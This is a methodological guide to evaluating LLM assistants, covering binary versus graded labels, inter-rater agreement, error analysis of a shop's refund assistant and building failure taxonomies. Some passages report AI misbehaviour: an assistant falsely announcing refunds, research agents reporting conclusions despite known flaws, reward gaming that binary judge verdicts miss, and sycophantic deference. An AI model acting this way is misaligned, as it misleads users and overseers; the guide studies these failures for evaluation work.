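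The formula also applies when a team compares two versions of a prompt, provided the improvement is small. An improvement of δ standard deviations raises the pass rate by about h × δ, while the labels themselves have a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)]. Dividing one by the other and squaring gives the same share. The cost rises as the pass rate moves away from 50%, which is what happens as a product gets better:

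| Pass rate | Information kept | Break-even speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |

Of 100 traces from the shop's assistant, 90 pass. Suppose a new prompt improves the quality of its explanations by 0.4 standard deviations, and the team labels 100 traces from each version. On a fine scale, the expected difference is 2.8 times its standard error, which most people would accept as a real improvement. With pass/fail labels, the pass rate rises from 90% to about 95.4%. That difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

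A real scale also loses some information because it has a limited number of points. If labellers use the categories equally often, three categories keep about 79% of the information and five keep about 89%. Adding the third category helps more than adding the next two together. At a 50% pass rate, pass/fail labelling has to be about 1.4 times as fast as labelling on a five-point scale to break even.

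The claim on hamel.dev that scales need larger samples could still be true if people used scales very erratically. At a 50% pass rate, a pass/fail label has a correlation of 0.80 with the labeller's impression, so a rating carries less information than the label only if its correlation with that impression is below 0.80. At a 90% pass rate, ratings would have to be even more erratic, with a correlation below 0.58.

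Clinical trials show a similar pattern. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* reports on a study of 21,435 randomised trials by Erik and the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. The 14,211 trials with a binary outcome had larger samples on average than the 7,224 with a numerical outcome, but larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a binary outcome.

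The effect can be smaller in practice. *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need* (Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many paid online workers are needed to judge whether documents are relevant to a search. That number depended on the search topic and on how well the workers agreed, while the choice of rating scale had only a limited effect.

A small trial of both formats can also mislead a team. MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 100 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable into two categories always weakens the correlation in the population, but it strengthened the observed correlation in 1,620 of 10,000 samples. Under those conditions, the less informative format would look better by chance in about one trial in six.

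### How consistently people use a scale

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person repeated the ratings on eleven scales with from 2 to 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

| Points on the scale | Correlation with the same person's later answers | Correlation with their overall rating | "Quick to use" (0–100) | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
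|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |

Scales with two to four points did relatively poorly, and results improved with more points, up to about seven. A less reliable measure needs a larger sample to show the same difference, so these results also contradict the claim about sample size. Respondents thought the two-point scale was barely quicker to use than the five-point one, and they strongly disliked how little it let them express.

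But the differences in the first two columns are modest. The two-point scale was significantly less stable than scales with six to ten points, but not significantly less stable than the five-point scale. The scales did not differ significantly in their correlation with the overall rating, which ran from 0 to 100 and so may have favoured longer scales. Three points did no better than two, contrary to what the information formula predicts.

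Preston and Colman measured whether people agreed with their own earlier ratings, while the argument for pass/fail is mainly about whether labellers agree with each other. Two labellers can disagree about four boundaries on a five-point scale but only one on pass/fail. However, a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters less than one between pass and fail. If one labeller gives a wordy refund reply a 3 and another gives it a 4, the average score barely changes.

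Pass/fail labels can also hide differences in where people draw the line between pass and fail. Dolnicar and colleagues used each student's two sets of answers to estimate where on the six-point scale that student switched from yes to no. They did this because earlier researchers had cut scales at the midpoint, which assumes everyone switches at the same place.

### Why agreement figures do not compare across scales

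The number of categories changes the measured agreement between a human and an LLM judge, even if nobody's judgement changes. If a team compares the formats this way, higher agreement alone doesn't show which one is better.

Suppose a human and a judge each grade 100 refund replies as poor, fair or good. They give the same grade to 60 replies, 20 at each level. On the other 40 they are one grade apart, with 10 replies in each of the four possible combinations. If the team then counts only "good" as a pass and merges the other two grades into "fail", the 20 disagreements between poor and fair disappear.

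| Method of comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three grades, all disagreements equal | 60% | 0.39 |
| Three grades, disagreements weighted by squared distance | 60% | 0.67 |
| Pass/fail | 80% | 0.52 |

The replies and the judgements are identical in every row. Raw agreement is higher with two categories because raters have fewer ways to differ. Kappa depends on how often each category is used and on whether a small difference between ratings counts as a full disagreement. The same data can therefore favour either format, depending on the version of kappa.

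Splitting can also make two graders look less alike than they are. MacCallum and colleagues give the formula for two normally distributed measures that are both split at the mean, correcting an error in Cohen's paper:

correlation after both splits = (2 / π) × arcsin(correlation before)

If the human's and the judge's impressions correlate at 0.80, their pass/fail labels correlate at only 0.59. Kappa is also 0.59 here, because both pass half the replies.

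Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated pairs of raters and found that reliability was always lowest with two categories and rose until about seven. They held raw agreement fixed while they changed the number of categories. When raters matched exactly on 60% of cases, for example, reliability was 0.54 with seven categories and 0.59 with 100. With two equally common categories, 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20, because guessing would already produce 50%. Two raters who choose the same point out of 100 in 60% of cases are far more precise than two who agree on 60% of yes/no answers. The results are useful for interpreting a given level of raw agreement, but they don't show that the same people would become more reliable with more categories.

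### Language models on different scales

Model judges have to use the scale too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared binary and graded labels. They had four small open models judge the relevance of passages to search queries, once as relevant or not and once on a scale from 0 to 3. They then compared the results with human labels from two standard collections.

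Kappa was higher with two categories for every model on both collections. For Qwen-3-8B on the first collection, it was 0.42 with two categories and 0.22 with four. Some of the gap would appear even if the models judged equally well in both formats, as with the 100 refund replies, so the higher kappa is weaker support for binary labels than it seems.

The researchers then converted the four-grade labels into relevant and not relevant. The models overrated fewer passages this way than when they chose between two categories directly. A likely reason is that the conversion counts a grade of 1, "related", as not relevant. The models often gave irrelevant passages a low positive grade but seldom the highest one. When they had only two categories, they may have labelled some of these passages "relevant". The models had at most eight billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

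*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in their range, not in their number of categories. The study also had no binary scale, so we can't tell from it whether pass/fail would have produced higher agreement than 0–5.

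Changing the scale can change what a model's score means. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of texts on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers or fractions, and came with or without negative numbers. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect. The average score moved by about 0.10, and about 20% of texts changed category when the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high.

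A detailed scoring guide did not make the models less sensitive to the scale, though more reasoning did help the open models. The results from Jo and colleagues show that a team can't switch a judge from a five-point scale to a ten-point one and treat the scores before and after as one series. Their study did not test pass/fail either, so it doesn't show that pass/fail is more stable.

### Whether a binary decision needs binary labels

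The shop's choice about releasing a prompt is binary, but it depends on results from many traces, so the individual labels can be more detailed than the decision. A commenter on Erik's post gives the example of a track coach, who either selects a runner for the Olympics or doesn't, but still uses a stopwatch that shows times rather than just "fast" or "slow".

A team can record grades and apply a cutoff later. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether stored memories about a user distort an assistant's replies. A judge scored the distortion from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as failures. They could report a failure rate and still distinguish mild distortion from severe. A team with only pass/fail labels would have to label the outputs again to make that distinction.

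A cutoff applied afterwards may not match the decision people would have made directly, as the differences among Dolnicar's students suggest. The team should set the cutoff before it sees the results, or it may choose the one that favours the new prompt.

Sometimes the binary result is what matters. Another commenter on Erik's post recalled a trial that found the flu drug Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 12 hours on average. In the commenter's account, the drug often prevented illness if people took it at the first sign but did little if they took it a few hours later, so the average described hardly anyone. Erik replied that there might be a better measure than sick or not sick, but agreed that binary outcomes sometimes make sense. Similarly, the average quality of all the shop's payments would obscure a payment to the wrong customer.

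### What a training process can exploit

Finer labels matter more when a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards. The model produces many answers, the judge grades them, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones graded highly. The model can change in ways the verdicts don't measure.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes one such change mathematically. Imagine that a judge's verdict on clarity depends on an unreported score out of 100, with a cutoff at 60. A *stretch* moves every score further from the cutoff, or closer to it, in proportion to its distance:

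new score = 60 + d × (old score − 60)

If d is 2, a score of 70 becomes 80 and a score of 50 becomes 40. No score crosses the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. After the stretch, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 20. In both cases the cutoff of 60 is one standard deviation below the mean, so 84% of answers pass. The pass rate depends only on (mean − cutoff) / standard deviation, so it can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

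A second cutoff at 50 separates "partially met" from "not met". The stretch almost triples the share of answers below 50, from 2.3% to 6.7%, although the pass rate doesn't change. Two cutoffs give two equations, which are enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation.

Cole proves the general result for any number of criteria with jointly normal scores. With pass/fail verdicts, the scores on each criterion can be stretched independently without changing any verdict or the pattern of agreement between criteria. Adding a third grade to a criterion rules this out for that criterion, provided the cutoffs stay fixed, and a fourth or fifth grade would not rule out any further stretching. Cole therefore recommends asking the judge whether each criterion is fully, partially or not met, and giving rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

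To test this, Cole trained a small model on mathematics and science problems, with another model judging seven criteria. Cole estimated the distribution of scores, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 changed the distribution of three-grade verdicts. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time. A real team could do no better, because it would have to estimate the distributions before and after the stretch, whereas this test used the exact ones.

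The experiment shows that the verdicts can miss such changes, but not that this is common. Cole constructed the stretches, and four searches found no naturally occurring change that the verdicts would miss. The mathematical model approximately fitted the two sets of problems but failed on a third set, about health.

Three grades, like any other scale, also cannot distinguish a more flattering answer from a better one if the judge raises its scores on every criterion in the pattern that real improvement would produce. In one constructed example, two models received identical distributions of grades although their implied accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points. Detecting the problem requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers or a person reading the outputs.

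Cole's argument applies less to a person labelling the first 100 refund traces, who reads the answers and can write in the notes that the bad explanations have become much worse, even if the pass rate stays at 84%. The argument applies more directly if the shop later lets an automated process revise the prompt to improve a judge's ratings.

### Several yes/no checks in place of one scale

For teams that want to track gradual improvement, hamel.dev suggests splitting a quality into parts and checking each one. Instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, a labeller could record that a reply included four of five expected facts. For the refund assistant, these might be the amount, the payment method, the expected date, the reason for the decision and who to contact if the money doesn't arrive.

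The total is a scale from 0 to 5, so this approach allows for degrees of quality. Its advantage is that each point has a definite meaning. If the average falls from 4.6 to 4.1, the team can see which fact has gone missing, whereas with a general rating they would have to go back to the notes to explain the fall.

Scoring several criteria separately has drawbacks besides the extra verdicts. A simple total counts a missing contact address as much as a wrong amount. Related criteria can also overlap. Wu reports that Instacart's judge sometimes marked several criteria as failed when only one clearly was, which would make one mistake count several times in a total.

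Adding more yes/no checks does not remove the problem Cole identified, because each check still has a single cutoff. This matters little when the check is whether the reply states the amount, since replies hardly differ on that beyond yes or no. It is a problem for "Was the tone warm?", because the labeller has to turn a matter of degree into yes or no. Tone is also hard to break into smaller checks that together capture it.

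### When to move to finer labels

The best argument for starting with two categories is that early labelling is meant to discover failures rather than measure them. The shop doesn't yet know how its assistant fails, and hamel.dev recommends binary labels at this stage "to understand what 'bad' looks like". If a kind of failure occurs in 3% of traces, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 traces is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, however many categories the label has. Cohen's 38% loss applies to detecting relationships and differences, which the team isn't yet trying to do. The team needs someone to read the traces and explain what is wrong, and having to pass or fail each one gives that person a reason to decide whether a flaw matters.

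hamel.dev calls numeric labels "advanced and usually not necessary". That is reasonable advice for discovery but too strong for a product that already passes most of the time. At a 95% pass rate, pass/fail labels keep less than a quarter of the available information about general improvement. A team should consider finer labels when most outputs pass and it needs to compare versions, when the remaining differences are matters of degree, or when the grades will serve as training rewards.

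Before making the change, the team should be able to describe each grade and give an example. If the team is grading how clear a refund explanation is, "partially met" might mean that the customer can work out what happened but has to reread the message. The team can then have the same person grade a sample of traces twice, a week or two apart. If the two sets of grades differ too much, the scale needs better descriptions or fewer points.

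An extra grade for failures helps the shop decide what to repair first, while an extra grade for passes helps it detect whether a new prompt is better. Suppose 90% of traces pass. Under the same normal model as before, dividing the failures into 7% minor and 3% serious raises the information kept from 34% to only 35%, because the 90% that pass still share one label. Dividing the passes evenly into "acceptable" and "good" instead raises it to 76%.

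The shop can make either addition and keep its original question. The labeller can first mark each trace pass or fail, then choose a grade within that category. The failure rate stays comparable with earlier rounds if the standard for passing doesn't change, and the labeller still has to make the decision that a middle score would let them avoid.

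## From labels and notes to a list of failure types

The head of customer service has read 100 refund traces and failed 10 of them. The count shows that the assistant needs work, but not what kind. All ten failures could come from one faulty connection to the refund program, or each could have a different cause. The count could also stay at 10 in the next 100 traces even if the assistant's behavior changed. For example, a new prompt might stop it from announcing refunds that never happened but make it refuse more customers without saying why.

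*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in groups of language models that debate a question before answering. Raising the number of models from three to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger groups more often overrode a model that had the right answer. A designer who saw only the failure rate would conclude that group size hardly matters. The breakdown by type gives the designer a specific problem to work on, namely how the group handles a dissenting answer.

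A team builds its list of failure types by having the labeller write notes on traces (open coding) and then grouping the notes by type of failure (axial coding). It repeats both steps until new traces reveal no new failure types, a point social scientists call *saturation*.

### From notes to named types

These are the notes on eight of the ten failed refund traces:

| Trace | Note |
|---|---|
| 1 | Told the customer the refund had gone through, but the tool call failed. |
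| 2 | Refund program timed out. Reply still promises £25 by Friday. |
| 3 | Says the refund is done. Never called the refund program. |
| 4 | Refused at 20 days. Policy allows 30. |
| 5 | Right to refuse, but never tells the customer why. |
| 6 | Customer asked twice why we refused and got the same sentence back. |
| 7 | Refunded both mugs. Only one was broken. |
| 8 | Four paragraphs to confirm £6. |

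Each note describes what went wrong in enough detail for a colleague to find it in the trace. "Bad refund" is too vague because it could describe many different failures. Researchers sometimes record more, as in *AgentRx* (2026), where annotators wrote down the step number, a short description tied to the trace and a reason for each failure. They marked every failure in a run, not only the first, including those the agent later recovered from.

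Grouping the notes by topic can combine failures that need different repairs. Traces 1, 2, 3 and 7 would all fall under "refund problems", but the customer received nothing in the first three and too much in trace 7. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), an answer on Husain's website, gives a similar example, in which a language model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

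Groups can also be too narrow. Traces 1, 2 and 3 involve an error, a timeout and a missing call, but they can share a type because one rule would cover all three: never confirm a refund until the program reports success. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) explicitly sorts AI agents' failures by remedy, separating those that need repairs to the surrounding software from those that need a change in an agent's role or more knowledge of the task. On this view, no single list of types is the correct one, and two teams could reasonably sort the same notes differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests aiming for about five to ten groups.

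The other two failures were another false announcement and another long reply, which gives the shop five types:

| Failure type | Traces |
|---|---|
| Announced a refund that had not gone through | 4 |
| Refused without explaining why | 2 |
| Reply too long | 2 |
| Applied the wrong return period | 1 |
| Refunded more than was due | 1 |

In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, his notes on Husain and Shankar's course, Strick van Linschoten (2025) passes on the advice to define each failure type so that a reader can answer yes or no to whether a trace shows it. The labeller can then recheck all 100 traces for every type, including those that had no name at the first reading. The counts may rise and add up to more than 10, because a trace with a false announcement can also be too long. Strick van Linschoten lists skipping this second check as a common mistake.

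Four false announcements in 100 traces are a good reason to act. The failure types that appeared only once or twice are too rare in this sample to rank. Across all the shop's traffic, wrong return periods could easily be more common than long replies.

Counts also depend heavily on who or what assigns the types. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used fixed rules to sort the wrong answers of models that work from long documents. Two people then sorted a sample of the same answers, and a blind review settled their disagreements. The rules put 74 answers into one type, "integration", but only 16 had that type in the final human labels. A team relying on the rules might have spent weeks on a problem that was much smaller than it looked. The two people also differed from each other, putting 30 and 18 answers in that type. The rules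 and the final labels matched on 51% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.355.

Passing traces are worth checking in the same way. Pitre and colleagues used a model to look for errors in 500 successful debates, without giving it the outcomes, and it found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Groups kept to a mistaken reading of the question after a correction in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failures would see many reasoning errors and might try to fix those first, even though they are about as common in successful debates.

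### Choosing which traces to read

The counts above describe the shop's traffic only if the 100 traces are a fair sample of it. *AI Evals* lists several ways to choose traces, and each has its own bias. The refund examples in this table are invented.

| Method | Refund example | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every conversation has the same chance | Repeats common requests, and a small batch can miss rare failures |
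| Clustering | Group conversations by content and read a few from each group | Gives unusual requests extra weight, and depends on how the software measures similarity |
| Outliers | Read the longest conversations or those with most tool calls | Favours visible trouble and misses short, confident mistakes |
| Complaints | Read conversations that customers rated badly | Misses failures that customers don't notice or don't mind |
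| Automated flags | Read what an existing evaluator marks as suspect | Favours failures the team already knows about |

A list of failure types that starts from complaints will favour some types over others. The kettle customer will complain when the £40 fails to arrive, but someone who received money for a kettle they had dropped will not report the mistake. Few people complain about a long reply either.

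Random reading has the opposite weakness, because much of it is repetitive. *Gleaner* (2026) reports on traces, which record the path of each request through software built from many small services. In a test system for booking train tickets, the most common 24% of paths accounted for 82% of the traces. If refund conversations are as uneven, most of a random hundred will be ordinary requests that the assistant handles in much the same way.

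Targeted methods find failures faster, but they distort the failure rate. *EviSearch* (2026) shows how large this distortion can be in a different task, extracting data from clinical trial reports. The system flagged about 16% of its table entries for review, and 27% of those were wrong, compared with about 8% of the whole table. Treating the flagged entries as typical would give an error rate more than three times the true one. Reviewing the flagged entries raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, so more than half of the errors were in entries that the system had not flagged.

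A team can correct the distortion if it knows each trace's chance of selection. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them with a complaint. The labeller reads 50 with a complaint and fails 30, then reads 50 of the others and fails 4. The combined result, 34 failures in 100, describes neither group. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

failure rate = (500 × 30/50 + 9,500 × 4/50) / 10,000 = 10.6%

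*Harness-Bench* (2026) allows for this kind of correction. For each combination of model and surrounding software, its researchers sampled 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, and they kept the selection probabilities. If an AI agent picks whichever traces look interesting, those probabilities are unknown and the correction is impossible.

*AI Evals* recommends starting with more exploratory methods, shifting toward targeted ones as the team learns, and keeping some random traces in every batch. The random traces may expose failures that the team's signals miss, and the team can analyse them separately to estimate a failure rate.

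A new product has no traffic to sample, so *AI Evals* has the team create test requests. The team first chooses a few ways in which requests differ, which for the shop might be the reason for the return, the customer's mood and whether the customer has contacted the shop before. It writes about 20 combinations of these by hand. A language model then adds more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a realistic message. Asking a model for test questions without this guidance is a common mistake and produces bland, repetitive ones. The resulting traces can reveal types of failure but not how common they are, because the team decided how often each kind of request appears.

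### How many traces are enough

*AI Evals* currently advises reading at least 30 traces unaided, working from a varied pool of about 100, and continuing while the team is still learning from new ones. Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain, on the course, described 100 as simply a number to get people started.

If a failure occurs in a share p of all traces, the chance that one random trace does not contain it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n independent traces contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

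chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of traces with the failure | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Thirty traces are usually enough to find a failure that affects one customer in ten. A hundred will probably reveal one that affects one in thirty, but more than a third of the time they will contain no example of a failure that affects one in a hundred. For a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure that affects a fraction p of customers, the team has to read about 3/p traces.

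The table is optimistic in three ways. First, it gives the chance of seeing one particular failure type, but a product usually has several. If ten unrelated types each occur in 3% of traces, the chance that 100 traces contain all ten is 0.952¹⁰, or about 61%. Second, a single example may look like an accident, and a failure that occurs in 1% of traces has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 100. Third, the labeller may overlook some failures. If they miss half the cases of a 1% failure, the chance of finding it in 100 traces falls from 63% to 39%.

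The calculation also assumes that someone reads all 100 traces. Husain and Shankar now suggest that after the first 30, an AI agent can pick out the most informative traces, so a person no longer has to read the whole pool in order. This works well for finding more examples of failures the labeller has already described. But if a failure occurs in 1% of traces and did not appear in the first 30, the labeller depends on the agent to recognise it without a description. The random traces in each batch are therefore more important when an agent is helping.

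*AI Evals* defines saturation as the point where new traces stop revealing failure types or changing existing ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security faults in code written by AI agents, made this a definite rule by stopping once two consecutive batches of 50 traces had produced no new kinds of note. A failure type present in 1% of traces has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, so a team can meet this rule and still have missed it. Saturation is good evidence that the team has found the common failures, but weak evidence that it has found the rare ones.

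Pitre and colleagues measured how many failure types appear in samples of different sizes. They labelled 3,211 failed debates with 26 fine-grained types, then drew random samples from them. On average, 50 debates contained 81% of the types, 200 contained 92%, 500 contained 95% and 2,000 contained 99%. All the broader categories appeared within 50 debates. The rarest type, in which one model defers sycophantically to another, occurred in only one debate.

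These figures don't support stopping at 50 traces. All of the debates had failed, and most had several types of error. The shop's first 100 conversations contained only 10 failures, so at that rate it would need about 500 random conversations to collect 50. The researchers were also counting labels that already existed, which is easier than recognising a new kind of failure.

### Lists of failure types in published research

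Several research groups have built lists of failure types this way and then tested whether other people could apply them. An early example was MAST, a list of failures in teams of AI agents, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts wrote open notes on 150 traces until no new kinds of failure appeared, and each spent more than 20 hours doing so. If each expert read every trace, that is at least eight minutes per trace, whereas Strick van Linschoten allows about an hour for all 100 of a product's traces. The experts ended up with 14 types. They labelled traces independently in three rounds of five, revised the definitions where they disagreed, and reached a kappa of 0.88.

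In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI agents that carry out whole research projects. Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and identified 45 failure patterns. Three experts then labelled a sample of 50 runs and revised the list over five rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.85. An automated judge applied the list to all 800 runs. In the most common pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during the final review and reported the conclusion anyway. To address this, the researchers propose having the surrounding software refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

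Both kappas were measured after experts had discussed their disagreements and rewritten the definitions. They show that people who helped shape a list can apply it consistently. A new colleague with only the written definitions might apply it less consistently.

Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks for AI agents drawn from many existing benchmarks, gives a better idea of how many failure types are hard to apply. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail on such tasks. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each read one failed run and describe its cause in a one-sentence note, and they grouped the notes into 18 candidate types. Two separate panels of three people then went through 182 failed runs. For each run, they decided whether each type matched and cited evidence from the run.

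Kappa between the panels was 0.66 when pooled over all types. Twelve types reached 0.5 on their own, and the researchers merged the other six into "Others". One panel had never used three of those six, including "Premature Termination", and had used a fourth, "Calculation Mismatch", as a catch-all for wrong numerical answers. Having two people apply a type makes it easy to find such problems, which are hard to foresee when naming it. The panels could reject types that came from the model's notes, but they had no step for adding failures missing from those notes.

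To test for missing types, people have to describe failures before they see the list. Pitre and colleagues did this with 200 of their failed debates. Language models had built most of their list by sorting evidence from the debates into six broad categories that the researchers had set in advance. Three annotators per debate first described in their own words what had gone wrong. The researchers then matched these descriptions to the list and found a suitable fine-grained type for 93.4% of the errors and a broad category for 98.1%. The first figure is good evidence that the list covers most of what people notice, though only in the kind of debates used to build it. The second is weaker evidence, because almost any error fits a category as broad as "reasoning failure".

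A published list may fit another product poorly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an early list for a set of experimental agent runs that left out the failures that dominated those runs, although public lists already covered related ones. The third version, based on the project's own traces, separated the failures along more dimensions. The shop could run a small version of the test by Pitre and colleagues. A second person would describe the failures in some new traces without seeing the list, and the team would count the descriptions that match no type.

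### How much of the work a model can do

A model can suggest notes, group them and count the results in minutes. The advice to annotate at least 30 traces before using one is meant to protect the labeller's judgement. *AI Evals* warns that early suggestions from a model can bias labellers, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would notice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes this risk as anchoring, the tendency to favour the first plausible option one sees. A labeller who reads a reasonable suggestion may accept it without considering what they would have written.

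*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such suggestions are, using human notes collected on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation and question answering. Several models tried to name the most important problem in each output, and another model judged whether the answer matched the human note. The strongest models matched in about two thirds of cases, and the weakest, a very small one, in 31%. The models had help that the shop could not give them. The prompt included the correct answer, and every output was already known to have a problem.

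The same researchers then had GPT-4o group its notes and compared its list with a person's. In a task of rewriting offensive sentences politely, both lists included sentences that were still offensive, replies in the wrong language and changes of meaning. The counts differed more than the types of failure did. The person recorded 7 sentences that were still offensive and 6 refusals, while GPT-4o recorded 12 and 2. A team using GPT-4o's list would have known about the refusals but probably given them low priority.

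These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a more recent system shows a similar gap. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, in which separate AI agents write the notes, group them and maintain the list until few new types appear. The researchers ran it with GPT-5-mini on three collections of agent runs for which experts had written lists and explanations. It recovered 74% to 91% of the experts' failure types and found some that their lists lacked, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then not carrying it out. Its list covered the expert's explanation for 82% and 88% of runs in two collections, but only 58% in the third, GAIA, a set of varied questions for a general assistant.

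A model's list of failure types is more trustworthy than its verdict on a single run, because a type that occurs in many runs gives the model many chances to notice it. For the shop, a model would be useful as a second reader that proposes types the labeller may have missed. Its counts depend on the individual verdicts, so the labeller should check them before using them to set priorities. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review, partly because different models may share blind spots.

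A model can also hide an important failure type by merging it into a broader group. In an example from *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?*, users keep complaining about "lag", but the model files the complaints under "performance issues" and no one notices that slow replies are the main problem. The guide recommends having a model do a first grouping after a person has written notes on 30 to 50 traces. Once the person has revised the groups, the model can suggest which types apply to new notes.

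### Deciding what to do about each type

Langfuse, which makes software for recording traces, ends its guide to error analysis with a choice between fixing each failure type, measuring it with an evaluator and just monitoring it. The evaluator can be a code check or an LLM judge, so the shop has four options.

| Failure type | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply too long | Fix at once | The prompt never asked for short replies |
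| Applied the wrong return period | Fix at once | An old version of the policy was still in the database |
| Announced a refund that had not gone through | Write a code check | The trace records whether the refund program succeeded |
| Refused without explaining why | Change the prompt, then build a judge if the failure persists | Someone has to read the reply to tell whether it explains the refusal |
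| Refunded more than was due | Only watch | It happened once and cost £6, and a check would have to work out which mug was broken |

The decisions do not follow the order of the counts, because the options take very different amounts of work. A code check for a simple rule may need only a few examples of each outcome to show that it works. For an LLM judge, *AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples per failure type and says to expect weekly maintenance. It also recommends 30 to 50 failures in each of the two sets used to refine and test the judge. The shop found unexplained refusals in 2% of its traces, so finding the 60 to 100 needed for both sets by random sampling would mean reading about 3,000 to 5,000 traces. The team would have to target them, for example by searching only among refusals.

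An automated judge also has to recognise each failure type. In the Harbor-Index study, people could apply 12 of the 18 candidate types consistently. After 14 rounds of adjustment, the judge's labels matched the human labels well enough on only six of those 12. If two colleagues can't agree on whether a refusal includes an explanation, the team should improve the definition before it spends time on a judge.

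A failure can be severe enough to justify a check before anyone has seen it happen. If the assistant can issue payments, a rule that no refund may exceed the order price takes minutes to write, and a single breach could cost more than a year of long replies. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing evaluators for imagined failures but makes an exception for specific constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like.

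*AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week between full rounds of analysis, mainly unusual ones. If the shop read 15 random traces a week, a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations would have only a 14% chance of appearing in a given week. To track excess refunds, the team would do better to read a few conversations each week in which a customer reported damage to part of an order.

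## Changing standards and disagreement between labellers

The shop's list of failure types can only be as accurate as the verdicts it is based on, and the head of customer service may not have judged the hundredth trace by the same standard as the first. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also changes their criteria, an effect that Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. A second labeller adds another source of variation.

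### The study behind the term

Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades and picks automated checks that match them. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was prompted to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, but no hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards they rated how well the checks matched their grades, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale. Several had said things like "I guess" while grading, and the researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

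Participants changed their criteria in two ways, and five of the nine did both. They *added* criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad output, and they *reinterpreted* criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

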